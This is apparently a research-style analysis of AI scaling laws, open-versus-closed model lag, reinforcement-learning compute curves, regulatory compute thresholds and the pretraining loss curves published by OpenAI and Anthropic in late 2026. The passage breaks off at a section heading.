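A newcomer can refit a loss law for roughly what it costs to employ one engineer. For example, it could train five sizes of model at each of seven compute budgets, rising from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP in roughly threefold steps. These 35 runs would take about 7.2 × 10²² FLOP. If each H100 ran as fast as it did for Llama 3, that would be about 53,000 chip-hours, or 73 chips for a month. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the runs would cost $80,000 to $160,000, about 0.2 per cent of the cost of the Llama 3 run at the same prices. Trying 256 settings for a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would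 add about a third to the cost.

Forecasting test scores costs more. For a model on Llama 3's scale, it requires a run with about a twentieth of the final compute, which would cost $2 million to $4 million. These sums leave out salaries, failed attempts and text preparation. Even so, hiding the exponents can't have held back a serious competitor for long.

### How far open models trail

Open developers can use every public method but few of the closed companies' private ones, so their lag should give a rough upper limit on the value of secrecy. Estimates of the lag differ mainly by type of test. Epoch AI has compared open and closed models on its capabilities index and on narrower skills. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private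 ones.

| What the comparison measures | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
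| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The private benchmarks are probably the fairer test, because a developer can't tune a model for questions it hasn't seen. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the lag formula gives a 2.3-fold advantage in effective compute for a four-month lag and an eightfold advantage for a ten-month lag. That advantage reflects the closed companies' extra chips as well as their secrets.

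Comparing individual models makes the secret methods look even less valuable. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after it, with about an eleventh of the compute in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Threefold annual progress in methods would explain a saving of about 1.7 times over that period, leaving an almost sevenfold saving unexplained. The estimate for GPT-5 could be badly wrong, or Moonshot may have tuned its model for well-known tests. Moonshot may also have trained on text from stronger models, which would give it some of the benefit of the leaders' secret methods without knowing them. Whatever the causes, these scores give little evidence of a large, lasting advantage for closed pretraining methods.

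### Better data and better models

Public methods alone improved a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and included changes to the network design, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The collections began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 they included UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection of text that a trained classifier had picked out as useful.

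Loss depends on the text, so Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks. They asked how much less compute the newer model recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score. Better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding them accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. A company that adopted both could therefore have cut the compute needed for a given score about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

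At this scale, the gain from data probably came from better text rather than more of it. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP should use about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText already had. Carefully chosen text helps a small model because its capacity is limited. A very large model has capacity to spare and needs trillions of tokens. Patel and Han argue that filtering too hard would mean repeating the same text many times during its training, which works less well than using a larger, messier collection.

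The experiment covers only public recipes, so it measures improvements that every rival could have used. It leaves out private filters, licensed text and the artificial training data that the large companies now use widely. Its runs are also too small to show much about which kind of secret is worth more. One H100, at the speed it reached in training Llama 3, could finish the largest run in about seven hours, and GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute.

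Epoch AI's estimate of threefold progress a year would compound to about 730-fold over six years. Secret methods may explain some of the gap between that and 44-fold. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate may also explain some of it, since the low end of its range, twofold a year, gives only 64-fold. Another possible reason is that many of the best improvements do little in a run as small as 10¹⁹ FLOP.

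### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some methods, which researchers call scale-dependent, save little compute or even waste it in small runs but save much more in large ones. Many of them fix problems that barely affect a model trained on one chip overnight. Patel and Han point out that longer runs on bigger models and more chips are prone to unstable training and shortages of memory and bandwidth.

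Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The table fills in the gains between those two points by assuming the gain grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. The last column applies the gain to curve A from the earlier worked example.

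| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute multiplier | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 | 0.012 |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 | 0.031 |
| 10²² | 1.8 | 0.037 |
| 10²³ | 2.4 | 0.037 |
| 10²⁴ | 3.1 | 0.033 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.0 | 0.028 |

A university group limited to 10²⁰ FLOP would probably dismiss the method, because it reduces loss by less than the 0.02 by which identical runs can differ. A newcomer that tested it in runs of up to 10²² FLOP would find a real gain. If it assumed that the gain stayed at 1.8 in larger runs, it would underestimate the effective compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by a factor of 2.2, or nearly four months of progress at twelvefold annual growth. It could do better by extrapolating the trend in the gain, but it could not check that the trend continued. An outsider trying to predict a leader's next model is even worse off, since it may not know that the method exists.

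Publishing such a method would help the leader more than smaller developers. In the example, the leader would get a fourfold saving, while a company training with 10²³ FLOP would get a 2.4-fold one. DeepMind's 2022 correction was more widely useful because a better split of compute between parameters and training text helps at almost any scale.

Even a company's own estimate of its progress depends on the scale at which it compares old and new methods. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company can report a gain of about three times. If it tests the new methods at the 2025 scale instead, the gain might be only 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold gains a year come from the first kind of comparison. A smaller rival that believed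 such a rumour would overestimate how much the same methods would help at its own scale.

### Staff moves and rediscovery

Secrecy matters less if methods spread anyway, as they did when several of OpenAI's scaling researchers moved to Anthropic. GPT-4's size did not stay secret for long either, and analysts now routinely put it at about 1.8 trillion parameters, based on leaks.

Companies behave as if staff carry valuable knowledge. Google DeepMind has used noncompete agreements to keep some departing employees, especially those on key projects, out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defends the agreements as standard. If methods improve threefold a year, a researcher who waits a year arrives with knowledge that is out of date by about a factor of three. At twelvefold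 annual growth, the wait protects a lead of about five months, nearly twice the lead protected by a six-month embargo on papers.

Rivals still had the older papers, and the record since 2023 suggests that enough new knowledge also spread for them to keep up. Google and Anthropic drew closer to OpenAI after it stopped publishing, and open models have not clearly fallen further behind. Epoch AI estimated their lag at about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026.

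The record would look much the same if rivals were inventing similar methods independently. That is plausible, because they face the same obstacles at the same scale, such as running short of memory. But rediscovering a method costs more than hiring someone who knows it. A researcher who changes jobs remembers what failed as well as what worked, while a team starting from scratch has to repeat the failed experiments. Google and other companies with billions of dollars to spend on experiments can afford that, but a newcomer with enough money for one large run probably can't.

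## Reinforcement learning and the end of a single public curve

Reinforcement learning (RL) begins with the base model that pretraining produces. The model writes many attempts at problems whose solutions a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Models trained in this way learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better if they can write more. A developer who wants a better model can therefore spend compute on pretraining, on RL or on longer answers, but in 2024 rivals had published scaling laws only for pretraining.

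### The o1 announcement

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports its scores on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 12 per cent of that year's problems on average, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83 per cent with a consensus of 64 attempts, and to 93 per cent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

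The announcement also charts o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used for RL and, separately, against the compute used for answering. Both charts put compute on a logarithmic axis, and accuracy rises in a roughly straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. The axes give no amounts that a rival could use for budgeting. The GPT-4 report kept that model's compute secret, but its loss chart did mark compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on pretraining but did not name them, and it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning from users.

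Rivals did learn that the method worked and had not yet levelled off, which may have been more useful than the missing numbers. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale reasoning models came in mid-2023, more than a year before the September 2024 announcement. DeepSeek and Google soon caught up, but both may have started on similar methods before the announcement, so it's hard to say how much it sped them up.

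### GPT-4.5

OpenAI had meanwhile followed the old curve with its next model, GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The company's engineers described it as an attempt at another tenfold increase in compute, and they trained it across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. They said that loss still fell predictably with scale, and that the small reduction in loss had given the model more common sense and a better grasp of nuance. They also said that data had begun to limit them in some respects, whereas compute had been the main limit on earlier models.

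The model had a poor reputation before its release. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a late-2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises press reports based on anonymous staff. The model, then code-named Orion, already matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished version improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Staff at Google and Anthropic described similar disappointments. Some of the shortfall was predictable. GPT-4 used about 67 times GPT-3's compute, and if gains follow the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase brings only about 55 per cent of the gain from a 67-fold one.

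GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly on the trend for models without reasoning training. The best of those models had been gaining about six points a year, which would take GPT-4's score of 126.2 in March 2023 to 138 by February 2025. The agreement may be partly built in, since Epoch AI probably used GPT-4.5 to fit the trend.

GPT-4.5 disappointed people largely because they compared it with o1, which OpenAI had built on GPT-4o, a much cheaper model to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, or 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's launch prices. The cost of running a model also matters in RL, because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from. With a fixed number of chips, a developer can give a small model far more practice than a large one.

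OpenAI was also short of chips for a bigger run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. Tying up around half its chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said. The pretraining law still held, and a rival that planned its 2025 model from it would probably have reached the forecast loss, but then had to compete with cheaper models that were better at maths and coding.

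### How far RL compute can grow

At first, developers could multiply their RL compute without adding much to the total, because they started with so little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, which was 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The table shows how much compute a developer would need for repeated tenfold increases if it started from DeepSeek's ratio and left pretraining unchanged.

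| RL compute ÷ pretraining compute | Total training compute, as a multiple of the starting total |
|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.0 |
| 0.375 | 1.3 |
| 3.75 | 4.6 |
| 37.5 | 37 |

The first increase raises the total by about a third, and the third increase multiplies it by eight. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI concluded that developers probably couldn't sustain the current growth in RL training for much more than a year. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as a developer's total compute. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months.

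The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about the gains from the extra compute. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he argues that companies have promoted the abilities gained through RL while playing down the end of pretraining scaling. He compared the two o1 charts and found that accuracy rises about half as steeply with RL compute as with answering compute. On tests such as AIME, a hundred times more answering compute typically raises a model's accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent. At half the slope, the same gain from RL would take 100², or 10,000, times more compute. Starting from R1-Zero's RL compute, that would be 375 times the compute used for pretraining.

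Ord's comparison is valid only if OpenAI drew both charts to the same scale, and it covers one model on one exam. It also treats RL and longer answers as alternatives, though a model learns through RL to make good use of a long answer. Still, whenever performance follows a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, each equal gain multiplies the compute required, and RL developers used up the early gains that took little compute much faster than pretraining developers had.

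### Attempts at a public law

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, made the most serious attempt to find a scaling law for RL like the one for pretraining. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 held-out problems as training went on. The study took more than 400,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's GB200s, over seven times as many as the 35-run pretraining ladder costed earlier, which used older chips.

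They found that a power law fitted the results less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems solved after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A developer can come close to the ceiling within a single RL run, whereas pretraining loss is still some way above its floor.

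Khatri's group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and used it to predict the score up to 100,000 chip-hours, and the actual scores followed the prediction closely. A similar forecast for a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours, stayed accurate up to 45,000. Each forecast reached less than three times as far as the data it was fitted to. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from separate models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, while Khatri's group had to complete about half of its first run before it could forecast the rest.

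Several later studies use a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed number of points. This straight line closely approximates the middle of the S-curve, so a developer can't easily tell from a short run which law applies. In the invented example below, the curve has a starting score of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 61 per cent, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 chip-hours. The line meets the curve at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 chip-hours.

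| RL compute (chip-hours) | Score on the S-curve | Score on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| 5,000 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| 20,000 | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| 40,000 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 58.6% | 67.8% |

The two forecasts differ by slightly more than one point at twice the compute used in the fit, and by nine points at eight times that compute.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison on an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps and then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The straight line predicted the later scores better when they trained on 48,000 maths problems alone, but when they added about 5,000 coding problems, the scores began to level off and the S-curve did better. Both laws forecast maths scores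 and the average score well but were much less reliable for individual coding and planning tests. A developer would therefore have needed to know the mix of training problems before choosing a law.

Companies' reports from 2026 support the straight line. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes "smooth, predictable gains" from RL, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL system for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to sustain such a climb over many thousands of steps. But companies have an obvious reason to publish runs that went smoothly, and a run that stops before reaching its ceiling will look straight.

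Pretraining still affects how much a developer gets from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the link in chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on puzzles with a known best line of play. Their law is

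score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where C is RL compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score almost perfectly at the largest RL budgets. The gain g was also larger for models that had trained on more games.

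The optimal share of compute for RL rose with the budget, from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same relationships between pretraining and RL. If they hold at commercial scale, which nobody has shown publicly, a developer could still use the old pretraining curves to forecast where its RL gains would start and, in part, how fast they would come. Meta evidently still relies on pretraining laws. It fitted one to a series of small models and found that its new recipe could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

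### Why an RL curve is hard to borrow

A company that wants to use another company's RL curve can't be sure how to read the compute axis. The table shows what the published work measures.

| Source | Measure of RL compute | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | no amounts given | AIME accuracy |
| Khatri and colleagues | chip-hours | held-out maths problems solved |
| Meta, Muse Spark | training steps | training tasks and a held-out test |
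| Shen and colleagues | FLOP | chess puzzles solved |
| Cheng and colleagues | chip-hours | maths, coding and planning tests |

A training step has no standard size. In Cheng's experiments, one step covered 8,192 attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each, or as many as 134 million tokens. In Khatri's usual set-up, it covered 768 attempts of up to 14,336 tokens each, or as many as 11 million. A developer who applied a curve measured in steps from one set-up to the other could misjudge the compute by a factor of twelve. Unlike in pretraining, researchers also have to decide how to divide compute between more problems and more attempts at each one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines this choice.

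The ceiling also changes with the training recipe. In one of Khatri's tests, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about two points. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings. A company that compared recipes in short runs could easily choose the worse one, much as Kaplan's experiments on small models gave the wrong split between parameters and text. Baidu's 2017 experiments suggested that rivals with different designs would still improve at a similar rate, but nobody has found that regularity in RL.

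Results also depend on the base model. Khatri's mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's score with a sixth as much RL compute. Cheng's group gave the same maths training to models from Alibaba and Google, and on many tests outside maths one improved while the other got worse. A company can download an open base model and measure how it responds to training, but it cannot do that with a rival's closed model.

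The most important difference between pretraining and RL may be what the models train on. Every large developer can collect similar web text for pretraining, but for RL a company has to build or buy environments, which are tasks with an automatic way to score the result. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or using Excel for financial models. Two developers with equal compute and the same RL method can therefore produce models with different abilities if they train them in different environments. A published scaling law fitted to maths problems won't predict how good either model will be with spreadsheets.

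### Did the companies fall out of step?

If RL arrived at different companies at different times, their progress should have sped up at different times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in November 2026 that this is what happened. The growth rate of Epoch AI's top score doubled in 2024, and almost all of that increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's best scores show no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. On this account, Anthropic's break was "the large-scale reasoning RL speedup" arriving late. Each company accelerated once, more than a year apart, so the frontier's growth rate did not double twice to reach four times the original trend.

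Epoch AI's scores give this some support. Anthropic's best model scored 126.5 in February 2024, 150.0 in November 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of about 13.5 points a year in the first period and 23 in the second. But the second rate comes from two scores only seven months apart. If the November score were three points too low and the June score three points too high, which is within Epoch AI's margin of error, the acceleration would disappear. The choice of models can also change the shape of a trend, so Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways when it tested whether AI progress had accelerated.

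The idea that RL reached Anthropic late has a second problem. Anthropic gained 13.5 points a year before the break, about the pace of the whole frontier after reasoning models arrived. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early in 2025, and it matched o1 within five months. So the company was probably gaining from RL well before late 2025. It may have sharply scaled up RL only then, which would still fit nostalgebraist's account, but nobody outside the company knows its RL compute.

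The more common explanation for the late-2025 break is that AI coding agents had started to speed up the companies' own research. nostalgebraist objects that nobody offered this explanation for OpenAI's similar break in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. But RL can't explain everything that sped up. Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so something besides RL had improved there by then. RL could explain most of Anthropic's break, and better pretraining could explain some of the later gains.

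It is also harder to tell who was ahead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered in late 2025 and early 2026. Yet OpenAI held the top score on Epoch AI's index for six months from December 2025. Both can be true if the insiders cared most about coding, where Anthropic was strongest, while the index averages over many skills. When companies choose their own RL tasks, a company can lead in the market it has trained for without having the highest average score.

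Even so, neither company fell far behind the other. If OpenAI had gained 14 points a year while Anthropic gained six, the old rate, the gap would have grown by eight points in a year, or nearly seven months of progress at OpenAI's pace. Instead, Anthropic took four to six months to match GPT-5, about as long as it had taken to match o1. The public pretraining curve can't explain why the gap stayed small, because much of the progress in those years came from a stage of training it doesn't cover.

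### Regulators had planned on the same curve

Governments had also relied on pretraining to be predictable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major rule on advanced AI, in force or in draft, was based on the assumption that more pretraining compute was the main route to more capable models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. These rules let officials watch a few companies with very large computing clusters and estimate roughly what their next models could do.

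RL weakens both parts of that plan. The updated DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well under the European threshold, yet it scored 16 points above GPT-4, which exceeds the threshold. Counting RL compute would not have put DeepSeek-R1 over the limit, because the RL stage was too small. The Act lets the European Commission classify a model by its capabilities instead, but Caputo expects the compute figure to matter more in practice, since officials need some way to decide which models to examine.

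Caputo wrote when many people thought pretraining was running out of text, and expected more companies to reach the frontier by other routes. Faster progress in pretraining during 2026 has made the idea that text was running out outdated. The problem with thresholds remains because a regulator who knows a model's pretraining compute still can't tell how much RL its developer has done, or on which tasks.

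## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, after more than three years of leading companies keeping such figures private, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. Twelve days later Anthropic did the same for its Claude models, going back to March 2023. Outsiders could now check whether the two companies had kept pace with each other in pretraining, the stage that the public scaling laws describe, as well as in finished products.

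Both companies gave safety as their reason for publishing. Pachocki wants developers to treat loss as a shared measure of how far AI has advanced, and to stop at agreed levels until they can monitor their models well enough to continue. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, welcomed the figures but argued that loss is a poor way to set limits.

### What the companies measured

Both charts plot loss against date rather than compute, so neither is a scaling law. Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training compute. As published, they show a rival how quickly OpenAI improved but not how much compute the improvement took, so the rival can't use them to fit an exponent or set a budget.

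OpenAI tested all its models on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The losses and scores in the next two tables come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both releases. The last column gives AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The table dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 to November because Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), came out on 9 November, although 机器之心 places the release in September.

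| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | not published |

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
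| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
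| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Claude predicts text three times better, because the companies tested on different text with different tokenizers and may also report loss in different units. A loss of 0.904 per token, for example, is about 0.23 per character if tokens average 3.94 characters, as they do for Llama 3 on English text. The yearly falls aren't comparable either, because a fall of 0.02 is a larger share of a small loss than of a large one, and the share depends on a loss floor that nobody outside the companies can estimate. Readers can compare only when each curve was flat and when it was steep.

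The AECI scores are on a single scale, but they also need careful interpretation. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration customers get, so Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may overstate Claude's advantage. For older models, AECI stays close to Epoch AI's public index, which gives o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 a score of 147.1. The two indexes differ more for newer models, and Claude Fable 5 scores about seven points higher on AECI than on Epoch AI's index.

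### When the curves turned down

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With so few points, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from four to ten. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so it didn't cause the change in slope.

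OpenAI had already reached a loss of 0.876 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then went back to smaller base models that predicted less well. A line from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra falls by 0.066 a year, three times the early rate rather than seven times. Whether OpenAI's pretraining stood still until 2026 therefore depends on whether one looks at the best base model it had trained or the models it was selling.

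For Anthropic, the next table gives the average yearly fall between pairs of models.

| Anthropic models | Period | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | April to November 2026 | 0.022 |
| Mythos Preview to the best unreleased model | April to November 2026 | 0.043 |

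机器之心's figures show a milder drop in Anthropic's curve in 2026 than the sharp one it describes. The rate of decline hardly changed among released models, and it roughly doubled only if unreleased models are included. An average over 14 months can hide a flat stretch followed by a jump, so Mythos Preview may have been a sudden improvement.

Anthropic's capability scores leave the same doubt. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger dprkay redrew METR's chart of the scores without trend lines, then with only the largest model in each generation, and then with public models only. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, but there are too few models to tell how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from a steeper slope.

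Release dates make the timing even less certain. Anthropic had a model with a loss of 0.238 in August but didn't release one that good until Fable 5.2, on 9 November. If OpenAI's delay between training and release was shorter or longer, two bends that appear a couple of months apart on the charts could have happened at the same time or half a year apart.

### Similar products from different pretraining

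If both companies had followed a public scaling law and increased compute at a steady rate, loss should have fallen steadily at both. Anthropic's loss fell by 11 per cent from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by another 10 per cent to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's barely moved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite coming nearly three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

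Some of the flatness may come from OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which its chart may not correct for. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, GPT-4o's loss looks too high beside GPT-4's, and OpenAI's models improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the chart suggests. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have produced the bend in 2026.

Over the same years, the two companies' products were rarely more than a few months apart on Epoch AI's index. The companies therefore did not need matching progress in pretraining to stay close, which counts against the roadmap claim, at least for 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, and so do three Sonnet models released over eight months. Both companies evidently spent that period getting more out of base models that had hardly changed, although no public scaling law included guidance to do so.

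The steeper falls in loss in 2026 fit the claim a little better, since both companies returned to pretraining at around the same time. But they may have been responding to the same events. The easiest gains from reinforcement learning were gone, and large clusters of new chips were coming into service. A shared scaling law could have given both companies a reason to pursue bigger or better pretraining, but it had given them the same reason in 2024, when neither acted on it for long.

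### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The most mundane explanation for the bend in OpenAI's loss curve is that the company was working through a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to apply its stored-up methods and then use its accumulated chips in a few progressively larger runs, possibly overlapping. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

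The arithmetic gives gw some support. By OpenAI's 2020 law, with its exponent of −0.05, a fall of 0.156 in a year from a loss of 0.88 would take about 50 times more effective compute, far more than ordinary growth provides in a year. But the whole fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, from 0.904 to 0.761, needs about 31 times more. Those models came out 30 months apart, and compute that grows fourfold a year would grow 32-fold in that time. The match is partly luck, because the exponent came from web text and not from OpenAI's code, and better methods should have increased effective compute further. Still, the result is roughly what one would see if a company had fallen behind its own trend and then returned to it.

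AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest consequences. If models now speed up the work of improving their successors, the steeper slope could last or get steeper. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027. This forecast doesn't show that AI caused the break in February 2026. Anthropic investigated the question for Mythos Preview by interviewing the people involved, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from the models of the time.

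More compute may also have contributed, but OpenAI's chart can't be used to separate its effect from that of better methods, and a backlog would involve both. Whether the improvement comes from a backlog or from AI assistance matters for forecasts, because a company can use up accumulated chips and ideas only once. The slope should ease after a few more models if gw is right, but not if AI assistance accounts for most of the improvement.

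Toby Ord, who had criticised the efficiency of reinforcement learning, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Ord also objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall much faster than their loss on text in general. Raschka gives choosing the share of code in the training data as an example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains. A developer that raised that share would almost automatically lower its model's loss on a codebase.

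Some evidence from other companies' models counts against this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all dating from after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and swapping one for another hardly changed the results. That makes a pure code effect less likely, but OpenAI could have shifted its training mix more abruptly than the open developers did. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the loss on ordinary web text for the models in its curves.

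### Why the test scores did not bend with the loss

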